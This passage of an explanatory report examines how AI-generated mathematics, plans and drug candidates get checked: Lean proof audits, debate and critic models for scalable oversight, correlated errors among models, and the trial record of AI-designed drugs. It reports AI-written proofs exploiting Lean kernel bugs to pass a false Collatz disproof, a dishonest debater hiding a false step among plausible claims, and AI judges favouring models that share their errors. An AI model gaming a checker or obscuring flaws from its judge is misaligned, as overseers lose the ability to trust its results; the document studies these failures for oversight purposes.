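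OpenAI's records listed the review as done by agents. Kallel and El Louadi acknowledge that this doesn't prove no person read the statements.

One of the ten results led to a public dispute. In mathematics, a group is a collection of operations that can be combined and undone. Mathematicians can build a larger object from any group, called its von Neumann algebra. In the early 1980s Alain Connes conjectured that for certain rigid infinite groups, the algebra determines the group. OpenAI's model constructed infinitely many different groups of this kind that all have the same algebra.

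Within a day, a critique appeared claiming that these groups failed one of the conjecture's conditions. A mathematician at OpenAI rebutted it, and other readers found an apparent error in the critique. The critique looked machine-written, and the institution named on it seemed to exist only as a website. Some people asked language models which side was right. Four weeks later, Kallel and El Louadi found no public record that a qualified specialist had read the 223-line statement and reported what it meant.

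They seem mistaken to regard the disputed condition as the hardest kind of mismatch to audit. By their own account, the formal statement includes the condition and defines it in the standard way, so the kernel has already checked that the groups satisfy it, unless the kernel itself has a fault. The specialist needs to check the 22 local definitions instead. For example, the definition of property (T) considers only a limited range of the spaces on which a group can act. This does no harm for countable groups, because the property can be tested on spaces small enough to fall within that range. A specialist could settle that point in minutes once somebody raised it.

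The conjecture's status no longer depends on the outcome. Zhou's *ICC property (T) groups without W\*-superrigidity* (2026) also disproves it, by constructing two groups, and its proof is written for human readers. Zhou had a preliminary manuscript by July 27, before OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI built its groups from two parts and varied one of them, while Zhou kept both parts fixed and varied how one acts on the other. The two disproofs aren't fully independent, because they rely on the same general principle and Zhou found the construction mainly with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, though Zhou checked the argument personally.

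*A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examined 18 assessments of the ten results and found no surviving confirmed error in any main theorem. Only one assessment covered Connes's conjecture, and it was favorable. So the conjecture is false, but as of September 10 nobody had independently reproduced OpenAI's stronger claim of an infinite family.

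Their audit also describes a false alarm. An early review of another result reported an error in a formula about the probability of failure. Software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped a bar over one symbol, which turned the formula into one about success. The objection was plausible for the altered formula, but the reviewers withdrew it after looking at the original page.

### Finding the auditor in advance

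An OpenAI result from May had a much smoother reception. A model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős posed in 1946 about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. On the day of the announcement, Noga Alon, Thomas Bloom, W. T. Gowers, Daniel Litt and Will Sawin published a shorter version of the proof that they had worked through and verified themselves. Sawin later improved the result.

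Kallel and El Louadi contrast this one-day success with the month of argument over Connes's conjecture. The comparison of times is unfair because, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, OpenAI had privately asked mathematicians to verify the proof before announcing it. Still, the company had found willing experts for the May result, and there is no such arrangement for August in its records. Kallel and El Louadi recommend making the statement audit a named job, paid where possible, and recording who did it. A company that orders a formal proof could require this in the contract.

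The person who posed the question or wrote the original theorem is often the best person to check the answer. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a project in which AI agents wrote all the Lean code for a result in quantum computing. An author of the original paper then helped the team check the main theorem and every definition it depends on, down to Lean's basic vocabulary.

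The auditor has far less to do if the theorem's statement is already in the library. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written with Anthropic's Claude. It consisted of more than 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note. Fukui (2026) reports in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* that two organizations responsible for Lean and Mathlib certified the proof the next day. Volunteers rebuilt it on their own computers, and several independently written checkers accepted it. Nobody had to work out what the theorem meant, because it used Mathlib's existing definition of the hypothesis.

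The volunteers certified 17 million lines in about a day, while the 223 lines on Connes's conjecture were still in dispute after four weeks. The fame of the Riemann hypothesis helped, since dozens of people were eager to check it. The other advantage was the use of library definitions, which a buyer can require wherever they exist, though often they don't. Browning and colleagues considered 207 recent papers and ruled out 74 because they judged them too hard to state with the current library. Many of the others remain undone.

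Writing a proof in Lean can also expose a gap that no reader has found. Fukui, a psychiatrist, submitted a proof about magic squares to a number theory journal. The reviewer thought it almost certainly contained a hidden mistake, but declined to look for it and suggested formalizing the argument instead. Fukui did so with AI agents and discovered that the last step depended on a claim the manuscript never proved. The reviewer saved many hours of reading by passing this work back to the author.

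### Hundreds of papers, and five experts on one

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the results in its October release of 722 papers took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time each. The company withdrew three papers the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*.

According to early accounts, 162 papers had computer-checked proofs. OpenAI promised to add more, and in November the Xena Project, which promotes Lean, put the share of papers with such proofs at about 45%. That leaves roughly 400 papers without one. Reading each of those once, at six hours per paper, would take 2,400 hours, and the statements in the formalized papers would still need to be audited.

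Kallel and El Louadi express the problem as two rates. A laboratory can produce proofs at a rate equal to its budget divided by the cost of one proof. A field can audit them at a rate equal to its available expert hours divided by the hours one audit takes. If 20 people in a field can each spare 50 hours a year and an audit takes 25 hours, they can audit 40 statements a year, however cheap proofs become.

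A single important result can attract much more attention. Later in October OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that the pure form of quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), a committee of five outside experts, accepted the result in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, but concluded that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work on which the proof rests, a problem that a proof checker's kernel could not have detected.

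### Whether a proof nobody understands is enough

DeMillo and Lipton object to the whole approach. They argue that mathematicians must read and absorb a proof before believing it. They also make two points that matter even to a buyer who only wants to know whether a statement is true.

Definitions can be wrong in ways nobody notices for a long time. In the 1750s Leonhard Euler gave a formula relating the numbers of corners, edges and faces of a solid with flat sides. It holds for a cube but fails for a picture frame, because of the hole. Mathematicians took about a century to work out which solids the theorem should cover. A formal proof wouldn't have settled which solids to include, and a quick statement audit won't settle a question that is still vague.

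They also point out that the kernel is software and may have bugs. They cite reports that in 2026 AI-generated proofs exploited faults in Lean, and that the kernel accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem. An independent checker called Nanoda accepted it too, because it had the same weakness. This is a serious risk for a large search, which may find a flaw in the checker before it finds a proof. And because anything can be proved from a contradiction, a false theorem in a shared library could make everything built on it unreliable.

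Fukui answers the 1979 paper in which DeMillo, Lipton and Alan Perlis first made their case. He agrees that mathematicians accept proofs through a social process, but argues that this process now takes place before and after the logical check, which anyone can rerun. People agree on the formal statement before the proof and work out why the theorem is true afterward. On the danger of bugs, he reports that two of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof had themselves been formally proved never to accept a false proof. That is better evidence than acceptance by a larger number of ordinary checkers, which might all share a fault.

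Mathematicians disagree about how much a verified but unread proof is worth. Benjamin Friedman writes in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that he believes theorems Lean has verified, but he calls this an appeal to authority and does not claim to know them. De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that a proof must give people understanding. Idrissi also values understanding most in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026), but adds that knowing a statement is true can be enormously valuable by itself. Idrissi's view is more useful for a buyer who needs a true statement, though a company that wanted to adapt the proof's method to new problems would still need somebody to understand it.

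### How debate narrows a check to one step

Lean can't establish whether a customer will open the gate at six in the morning, so most plans and designs need another kind of help. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed having two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. For the freight company's network plan, which rests on 200 claims, a debate could go as follows:

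1. One system presents the plan and its 200 claims.
2. Its opponent looks for a false claim and names one, such as that a certain ferry runs on Sundays.
3. The first system defends the claim, perhaps by citing a page of the ferry timetable.
4. The judge reads that page and decides who is right.
5. The winner receives a reward and the loser a penalty of the same size.

The judge checks only one claim, which costs $50. An expert checking claims at random, at the same price per claim, would have to check 180 of them, for $9,000, to have a 90% chance of finding a single false claim. If the disputed claim is complicated, the first system divides it into smaller claims and the opponent chooses among those. If each claim is divided into ten parts, three rounds are enough to get from a conclusion based on 1,000 facts to one of those facts.

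Irving and colleagues rely on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, each system does best by telling the truth, since its opponent would expose a false claim. They also proved that, with perfect players, debate lets a judge with limited time settle questions far beyond NP. For example, an opponent who denies that a timetable is the cheapest possible has to produce a cheaper one, which the planner can check. If the opponent produces nothing, how far the planner can trust the claim depends on how well the opponent searched.

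In an early experiment, the judge was a program that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time with random pixels and 88.9% of the time when two debating systems chose the pixels.

### How much human judgment a debate needs

The 2018 theory was impractical because, to be sure of winning the debate, an honest system might have to do exponentially more computation than the task itself required. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) removed this requirement in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. Their method applies to tasks that people could in principle do by following a written procedure, with human judgments at some of the steps.

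In a debate between two AI systems, one writes out every step of a procedure, and the other identifies a step as wrong. A human judge checks only that step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that the honest system needs only slightly more computation than the procedure itself, even if its opponent can use vastly more. The number of human judgments stays constant, however long the procedure is. If a procedure needed 10,000 judgments at $50 each, they would cost $500,000, compared with $500 for a debate that needed ten.

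When the human judgments are uncertain, for example because two planners might disagree about a route, the number of judgments needed grows roughly with the square of how sensitive the final answer is to small changes in them. It still doesn't grow with the length of the procedure.

These savings depend on an opponent that can find the wrong step. *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes how this can fail. A dishonest system can break a false conclusion into many plausible claims without knowing which one is false. Its opponent may be sure the conclusion is wrong but unable to find the false claim without an impossible amount of computation. The judge then sees a detailed argument in which the opponent can't point to an error.

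The prover-estimator version of debate, published in 2025, reduces this problem because the opponent no longer needs to locate the flaw in an argument. One system, the prover, divides its conclusion into smaller claims. The opponent, called the estimator, gives each claim a probability of being true. The prover then has to challenge one of these probabilities as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If the prover can't locate the flaw either, it can't reliably pick out an estimate to challenge.

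The guarantee requires that small errors in many of the estimates don't change the conclusion. An argument with several separate lines of evidence may meet this condition, but a long chain of reasoning often won't. A plan that needs 200 independent claims to hold, each 99.5% likely, has a 37% chance of being sound. If each claim is 99.9% likely, the chance is 82%. So this version of debate offers the least protection for proofs and plans that one false step would ruin.

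### What critics have caught

Debate has helped most in experiments where the debaters had information the judge didn't. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) tested judges on questions about stories they hadn't read. After a debate between models that had read the story, human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. AI judges improved from 48% to 76%. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel et al., 2024) tested a wider range of tasks and found mixed results when the judge had the same information as the debaters.

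A critic can also work without a full debate. In 2024 OpenAI trained a model to critique code, which McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues describe in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. Contractors planted bugs in programs to provide known errors for training and testing. On naturally occurring bugs in AI-written code, graders preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The critic also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the critic found about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

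OpenAI later used a stronger reviewer throughout its own software work. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025) explains that the company accepted some missed bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because engineers stop reading a reviewer's comments when too many of them are false alarms. Engineers changed their code in response to slightly more than half of the reviewer's comments.

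A buyer of one expensive answer should often make the opposite choice. Suppose a sensitive critic raises 40 objections to the network plan, and an expert paid $100 an hour can settle each one in half an hour. Checking them all costs $2,000. The plan has a 20% chance of containing a $1 million error, so if the longer list lowers the miss rate by even two percentage points, it prevents $4,000 of expected loss.

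Newer AI critics can find errors in research mathematics. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes an AI checker, OSVerify, that found a significant mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on important problems. OpenAI's internal review had missed these mistakes, and experts confirmed them, though the main conclusions survived correction. In another case, OSVerify found a major error in an AI-written proof. After GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, three reviews by OpenAI's systems found nothing wrong, but OSVerify found another error that invalidated the proof. OSVerify's developers chose these cases to demonstrate it, so these examples don't show how often it misses errors.

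### When the critic is weaker than the author

A company may have to use a critic less capable than the system that produced the answer. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied this problem using games in which one model tries to supervise another. They measured ability on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player with a 400-point advantage should score about ten points in eleven games.

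They also considered supervising in stages, where each model oversees a slightly stronger one. With a total gap of 400 points in general ability, they estimated the chance of success at the best number of stages:

| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, in which players try to identify hidden opponents | 13.5% |
| Finding a flaw deliberately hidden in code | 10.0% |
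| Wargames | 9.4% |

The chances fall further as the gap in ability widens. The exact figures come from particular games and a simple model of ability, so they may not apply to a network plan. The stronger model in these games plays to win, whereas most errors in a purchased answer are accidental and probably easier to find. But a buyer who saves money by using last year's model as the critic should measure how often it misses errors in the new model's answers.

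### Measuring the errors that models share

Idrissi asks two or three models what is wrong with a promising argument but does not count their agreement as independent confirmation, since models often share errors. *Kac's Walk on Rotation Matrices Mixes in Θ(n²) Steps* (2026), a proof found with AI, likewise treats agreement among AI agents as a reason to check further.

The freight company can measure the overlap by giving two critics 200 plans with known faults and recording which faults each one catches:

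| | Second critic catches the fault | Second critic misses it |
|---|---|---|
| **First critic catches the fault** | 150 | 10 |
| **First critic misses it** | 10 | 30 |

Each critic misses 40 faults, or 20%, and 30 of these are missed by both. If their errors were independent, both would miss only about 8 of the same faults. Adding the second critic therefore lowers the miss rate from 20% to 15%, rather than to 4%. For the network plan, this reduces the expected loss by $10,000, compared with $32,000 if the errors were independent.

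Any two checkers would miss some of the same faults, because some faults are hard for everyone to see. To find out how much of the overlap is specific to the models, the company can test human experts on a sample of the 30 faults that both critics missed. If the experts catch most of them, an hour of their time is worth more than a third model. If the experts miss them too, the company needs a different kind of test.

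*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found large overlaps in the errors of models from different companies. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but the more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

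In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found that models' errors become more alike as the models improve, after adjusting for how often accurate models agree because both are right. AI judges also gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled the judges' own. An AI critic may therefore be most lenient toward models whose errors it is least able to detect.

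Choosing a critic from another company is still a sensible precaution. *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026) describes a mathematics project in which models from Anthropic and OpenAI reviewed each other's work. The author also used Lean to check the technical details, with some listed exceptions, and personally checked the main formal definitions and statements. There is no reason to expect a proof checker's kernel to make the same mistakes as a language model, so where a kernel can be used, it adds more than another critic would.

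## Checking proposed drug candidates

To establish whether a new drug helps patients, somebody has to make the molecule and test it, first on cells and animals and then on people. A proof checker or an AI critic can't replace these tests. An AI system may propose a molecule for a few thousand dollars, but testing candidates until one wins approval costs hundreds of millions, most of it spent on those that fail. A company can't skip the final tests and can only choose which candidates reach them, so it matters a great deal how well the cheap early tests predict the results of the expensive later ones.

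### The tests in order

Most drugs work by changing what a particular protein, called the drug's target, does in the body. A computer program first scores molecules by how well they seem to fit the target. Chemists make the most promising ones, and biologists run assays, which are laboratory tests of whether a molecule binds to the target and what it does to cells. Chemists then improve the molecules further, and researchers give the best ones to animals and look for benefits and side effects. If the results are good, the company starts trials in people.

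Reliable prices for the early steps are hard to find, and many published comparisons come from companies with something to sell. *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026), a survey by the consultancy IntuitionLabs, reports claims by Insilico Medicine, which uses AI to find both targets and molecules. Insilico says it typically takes 13 months to reach a candidate, compared with about 4.5 years by the usual route. It also says the work before human trials on one drug, rentosertib, cost about a tenth of the $400 million or more that a traditional program would have needed. IntuitionLabs found no independent study that confirmed savings of any particular size.

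Trials in people are better documented. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* gives typical figures from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA):

| Phase | Main question | People | Duration | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | 20 to 100 | Several months | About 70% |
| 2 | Does it seem to work? | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
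| 3 | Does it work better than the alternative, and is it safe in a large group? | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | 25% to 30% |

Multiplying these rates suggests about 6% of the drugs that enter phase 1 get through all three phases. For cancer drugs, Sertkaya and colleagues put the figure below 5%, according to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*. They estimated that the three phases take an average of 10.8 years and cost $670.8 million, counting failed programs and the cost of capital. Their time estimate is several years longer than the durations in the table, probably because companies also need time to plan each trial and find patients for it.

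### Where a better early test saves the most

The following example uses invented costs per candidate and invented pass rates for laboratory and animal work. The pass rates for trials are the FDA's, with 27.5% for phase 3. The example assumes that every drug that passes phase 3 wins approval.

| Stage | Cost per candidate | Share that pass | Candidates per approved drug | Spending per approved drug |
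|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory work | $2 million | 50% | 63 | $126 million |
| Animal studies | $3 million | 50% | 31 | $94 million |
| Phase 1 | $5 million | 70% | 16 | $79 million |
| Phase 2 | $20 million | 33% | 11 | $220 million |
| Phase 3 | $100 million | 27.5% | 3.6 | $364 million |

The total cost of an approved drug is $883 million. The three trial phases account for $663 million of that, close to the estimate for cancer drugs. If each of the 63 candidates costs $5,000 to generate with AI, generating them all costs $315,000, or less than 0.04% of the total. Even if AI made all the laboratory work free, the total would fall by only 14%.

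Suppose the company develops a new test to run between the laboratory work and the animal studies. The test rejects half of the candidates that would fail in one particular phase and never rejects a good one.

| The test catches half of the failures in | Saving per approved drug | Most the company should pay to test one candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | $26 million | $0.8 million |
| Phase 2 | $132 million | $4.2 million |
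| Phase 3 | $274 million | $8.7 million |

Catching phase 3 failures saves the most money because those candidates incur costs at every stage, but it is also the hardest. A drug that fails in phase 3 has already looked effective in a phase 2 trial, so a laboratory test would have to reveal something that a trial in patients had missed. Catching phase 2 failures is more realistic.

If the test for phase 2 failures also rejected one in five of the candidates that would have passed phase 2, the company would need more laboratory projects for each approved drug, and the saving would fall from $132 million to $67 million.

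Szalay, writing for the OECD, calculates that cutting the failure rate by a fifth at every step, for example from 30% to 24%, would halve the cost of a project, because improvements at several steps multiply. The same change in the example above also cuts the total by about half, to $446 million. Szalay adds that in the earliest steps, where each failure is cheap, running fewer experiments saves more than lowering the failure rate.

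### Why a small gain in prediction can beat a tenfold search

*Predictive validity* is how well the result of a cheap test tracks the outcome that matters. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) measures it as a correlation. A test with a correlation of 1 ranks candidates exactly as their results in patients would, while one with a correlation of 0 is no better than choosing at random.

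Between 1950 and 2010, the inflation-adjusted cost of developing a new drug rose nearly 100-fold, even though research tools improved enormously. In the 1980s and 1990s alone, new methods multiplied the number of molecules a chemist could make in a year by perhaps 800. If drug discovery were mainly a matter of searching through more molecules, it should have become much cheaper.

Their model gives every candidate two numbers, a test score Y and a true clinical merit R. Both follow the normal distribution, and the correlation between them is the test's predictive validity. A candidate passes the test if Y is at least some threshold y. It is a good drug if R is at least another threshold r, which rises as regulators become stricter or rival treatments improve. The share of passing candidates that are good is

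P(Y ≥ y and R ≥ r) / P(Y ≥ y)

The threshold y also represents the size of the search. A company that accepts only the top candidate in 10,000 has to screen about 10,000 for each one it accepts, so screening more candidates lets it be choosier. If one candidate in 100 is good, the formula gives these shares of good drugs among those that pass:

| Correlation between test and outcome | Top 1 in 10,000 passes | Top 1 in 100,000 passes | Top 1 in a million passes |
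|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| 0.4 | 21% | 28% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 34% | 46% | 57% |

Raising the correlation from 0.4 to 0.5 helps about as much as screening a hundred times as many candidates. At a correlation of 0.1, screening more candidates achieves almost nothing. Scannell and Bosley found that across much of the range they studied, a change of 0.1 had a larger effect than a tenfold change in the number screened. They suspect that most people in drug discovery would dismiss a difference of 0.1 as experimental noise.

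They also compared single tests with sequences of tests, where each test passed the top tenth of candidates. One test with a correlation of 0.9 found one good candidate for every 14 screened. Three tests in a row, each with a correlation of 0.6, found one for every 70, and a smaller share of the candidates that passed were good. Adding a test can even lower that share if the new test mostly repeats the previous one and has little connection with the outcome, as with two AI critics that miss the same faults.

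To explain the puzzle, Scannell and Bosley suggest that good laboratory models of a disease lead to good treatments, which leave companies with less reason to work on that disease. The diseases that remain would then be the ones with poor models. The calculation shows that a small decline in predictive validity could cancel out large gains in speed, but not that such a decline happened.

The model assumes normal distributions, though Scannell and Bosley often got similar results with others. Its conclusions apply when good candidates are rare, as they are before clinical trials. The correlation must also hold among the very highest scores, because a large search selects its candidates from that range. It won't hold there if the scoring program gives very high scores to some poor molecules.

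The comparison leaves out how long each improvement takes. Computing ten times as many scores may take a week, while raising a correlation by 0.1 may take a research field a decade. A company may not even know whether it has raised the correlation. If 50 candidates had both test scores and clinical results, and the measured correlation was 0.4, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.61. Few companies have that many clinical results for one test, and they never get any for the candidates they rejected.

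### Larger libraries with the same scoring method

Virtual screening is the clearest case of a search that has grown faster than the laboratory tests used to check it. In its most common form, docking, a program fits a model of each molecule into a model of the target and scores the fit. A traditional laboratory screen covers 50,000 to 500,000 compounds, according to *Artificial intelligence and ultra-high performance computing methods and experiments for drug discovery*. Chemical suppliers now list nearly 100 billion molecules they can make to order. More than 4 trillion are available but not individually listed, according to *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP*.

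So far, larger libraries have mostly helped. *G protein-coupled receptors* describes a study in which Lyu and colleagues docked 138 million molecules against a dopamine receptor and tested some of them in the laboratory. They found 81 new types of active molecule, with a hit rate of 24%, and the hit rate fell steadily as the scores got worse. *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands* compares a library of 2.6 billion molecules with one of 7 million for the same target. The larger library supplied about 200 times as many high-scoring molecules and produced more potent hits. None of the hits from the smaller library had a measurable effect on the receptor's activity.

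However, scores improve only with the logarithm of the library's size, and a larger library also contains more artifacts, meaning molecules that score well because of a weakness in the scoring method. *Recent Advances in Omics, Computational Models, and Advanced Screening Methods* reports both effects, and adds that a much smaller proportion of the molecules in larger libraries resemble those found in living things.

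As with the timetables that scored well because of a faulty simulation, rare artifacts can fill the top ranks of a large search. If one molecule in 10 million were an artifact that outscored every real binder, a library of 7 million would contain fewer than one on average. A library of 2.6 billion would contain about 260, so a chemist who ordered its 100 best-scoring molecules would receive only artifacts. The results for the cannabinoid receptor show that this did not happen there. But the risk grows with library size unless the scoring also improves, so a method that worked on 2.6 billion molecules may fail on 100 billion.

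One precaution is to rescore the leading molecules with a method that makes different mistakes. *vScreenML v2.0* presents a machine learning classifier intended to remove false positives from docking results. Another precaution is to order and test some molecules from further down the ranking. If they bind as often as those at the very top, the top scores contain little extra information.

Either precaution requires enough laboratory tests to measure a hit rate. The team that studied the cannabinoid receptor tested only 34 molecules from its smaller library and acknowledges that this was too few for a reliable comparison. If five out of 34 molecules bind, the true hit rate could be from about 5% to 31%. With 50 hits out of 340, the range narrows to between 11% and 19%. A company that tests 20 molecules and reports a high hit rate may therefore just have been lucky. A laboratory would need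 to test about 200 molecules from each library to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between hit rates of 10% and 20%.

Molecules that an AI system designs from scratch can also do well at this stage. *Phenotypic AI-based design of cell-specific small molecule cytotoxics* reports tests of 45 molecules, which were either AI designs or close relatives of them, intended to kill some kinds of cell and spare others. Twenty had the intended effect, and 18 of those passed a second test across a range of doses.

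But drug projects seldom fail for lack of molecules that bind. From the dopamine results, Lyu and colleagues predicted that one molecule in 873 would bind reasonably strongly, which implies about 158,000 such molecules in their library. A drug must also reach the right part of the body, stay there long enough, do little harm and act on a target that matters in the disease. The supplement to *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026), a review by Andreas Bender and colleagues, shows how many properties a drug needs beyond binding.

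### The trial record of AI-designed drugs

As of October 2026, no drug that AI discovered or designed had full FDA approval, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Among drugs whose target and molecule both came from AI, rentosertib has the strongest evidence. It is Insilico's treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that Insilico took about 18 months to go from identifying the target, a protein called TNIK, to choosing a candidate. A phase 1 trial in 78 healthy people found the drug safe enough to continue testing.

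The phase 2a trial, published in 2025, randomly assigned 71 patients in China to one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. It mainly tested safety, but the researchers also measured how much air patients could forcefully breathe out. On average, this rose by 98.4 mL at the highest dose and fell by 20.3 mL on placebo.

The result is uncertain because each group had only about 18 patients. The 95% confidence interval for the average gain at the highest dose ran from 10.9 to 185.9 mL. IntuitionLabs also reports that seven patients stopped treatment because of liver problems, and four of them were also taking another drug for the disease. Only 67% of patients on the highest dose completed treatment, compared with 88% on placebo. If the patients who left were doing worse than those who stayed, the average gain may be too high. The result justified a larger trial but did not establish that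 the drug works.

The first patient in that trial received a dose in September 2026. The trial will compare rentosertib with placebo for a year in about 320 patients, and its registry entry lists October 2029 as the estimated date for the main results.

Two other drugs associated with AI have reached phase 3 or beyond. Zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, has finished phase 3. In two trials, 69% to 71% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on placebo, and the FDA expects to decide on it in early 2027. But Nimbus, which discovered the drug, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation and aimed at a target researchers already knew. Nimbus's head of research rejects the label "first AI-approved drug". GB-0895, an antibody for severe asthma that its maker improved with AI, is in two trials, each planned to include 786 people. Results should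 come in late 2028 or early 2029.

Other candidates have failed in different ways:

| Drug | Intended use | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| DSP-1181 | Obsessive-compulsive disorder | Entered trials in 2020 as the first AI-designed drug, dropped after phase 1 |
| BEN-2293 | Eczema | Met its safety goal in 91 adults but did not relieve itching or inflammation |
| VRG50635 | ALS, a fatal nerve disease | A blood marker of nerve damage rose when it should have fallen |
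| SGR-2921 | Cancer | The company stopped after two deaths related to the treatment |
| REC-994 | Malformed blood vessels in the brain | Dropped in 2025 despite an encouraging phase 2 result |

BEN-2293 shows most clearly why early success can mislead. The molecule was safe in people, but blocking the target the AI system proposed did not work as a treatment. A molecule that fit the same target better would probably have failed too.

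### Which comparisons with ordinary drugs are fair

Jayatunga and colleagues made the most widely quoted comparison, using drugs from more than 100 companies built around AI. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* reports that, in their data, 21 of 24 drugs succeeded in phase 1 (about 87%) and four of ten succeeded in phase 2.

These samples are very small. The phase 1 result is compatible with a true rate from 68% to 97%, which includes the FDA's typical figure of 70%. Other historical estimates for phase 1 are lower, between 40% and 65%, so the apparent advantage depends partly on which estimate an analyst chooses. The phase 2 result is compatible with a true rate from 12% to 74%, which could be a large improvement or a large decline.

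Even if the phase 1 advantage is real, it may not come from AI. Bender and colleagues point out that most AI drug programs work on well-understood biology, with chemistry that is less likely to cause safety problems. Drugs developed without AI might do just as well with the same advantages. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers another explanation for the gap between the phases. Phase 1 mostly tests properties of the molecule, which AI systems can predict fairly well. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients, which depends on biology that is less well understood.

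*Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets*, a newer and larger count by Haque and Sai-Palm, covers 117 drugs and other treatments from 63 companies, using data up to December 2025. Of these, 60 had completed phase 1 and eight had completed phase 2. Many of the others were still in trials, so the 7% that had completed phase 2 is not a success rate. The earlier count by Jayatunga and colleagues found more phase 2 results (ten), so the two counts must define an AI drug or a completed phase differently.

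If AI raised the phase 2 success rate from 33% to 43%, researchers would need results from about 180 drugs to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. At the current pace, that will take years. Until then, researchers won't have enough evidence to claim that AI has solved the problem of phase 2 failures or that it has made no difference.

A fair comparison would match AI drugs with ordinary ones that started at the same time, treat the same disease and act on equally familiar targets. Researchers would also need to decide in advance how to count drugs that companies drop for commercial reasons. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* notes that DSP-1181 had a favorable safety record, and that companies often abandon a drug because of competition or strategy.

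Claims about speed need the same care. Insilico's 18-month figure covers one successful program, from target to candidate. Haque and Sai-Palm found that the median company took 6.5 years from founding to its first phase 1 trial, a period that includes building the technology.

### Whether AI can shorten the sequence

Optimists expect AI to predict human biology well enough to remove some tests and shrink others. In *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026), the investor Robert Nelsen says that more data on cells and populations, together with regulatory reform, will eventually transform the industry. Szalay cites an estimate that AI guidance at every stage could save slightly over $1 billion per new drug if developers focus on the uses with the most impact.

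Animal studies are an obvious candidate for replacement because they often predict human results poorly. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* cites a finding that only about a third of highly cited animal studies led to matching results in randomized human trials. For stroke, researchers have found no evidence that animal results carry over to patients, despite heavy investment. Many of the original findings also don't hold up when another laboratory repeats the experiments, as the cancer biology replications showed.

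A replacement for animal studies based on human cells or patient records would not have to be perfect to do better than they do. But a company would need clinical results for many drugs to show this, and those take years to collect. Animal studies also look for harm throughout a whole body, which a dish of cells can't fully reproduce.

Sceptics base their case on the later tests. Bender and colleagues call AI's clinical impact so far "disappointingly limited". Bijan Salehizadeh, another investor whom Primack and Rychlewski interviewed, expects AI to help with statistics and paperwork but not with the expensive work of opening hundreds of trial sites and enrolling patients. Pearlman (2026), in *The Power of the Gatekeeper*, compares phase 2 to a slow toll booth where fast cars wait behind ordinary ones. If AI doubles the number of candidates without improving their quality, companies need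 twice as many trials and pay almost as much for each approval as before.

Some of the waiting is unavoidable. Each patient in the new rentosertib trial takes the drug or a placebo for a year because the disease progresses slowly, and faster computers can't change that. A shorter trial would need an early sign, such as a substance in the blood, that reliably predicted how patients would do later. Finding one is another problem of predictive validity.

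Cutting the discovery stage from 4.5 years to 18 months would still be valuable, because patients would get a successful drug three years sooner. Trials of cancer drugs take another 10.8 years, so the whole process would be about a fifth shorter. The two investors disagree mainly about whether AI can change what happens after discovery, which depends largely on whether biologists can collect better data. Primack and Rychlewski quote the writer Derek Lowe, who doubts that anyone knows how to clean up the existing cell data enough for AI to use it.

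### What an expert can review before laboratory work starts

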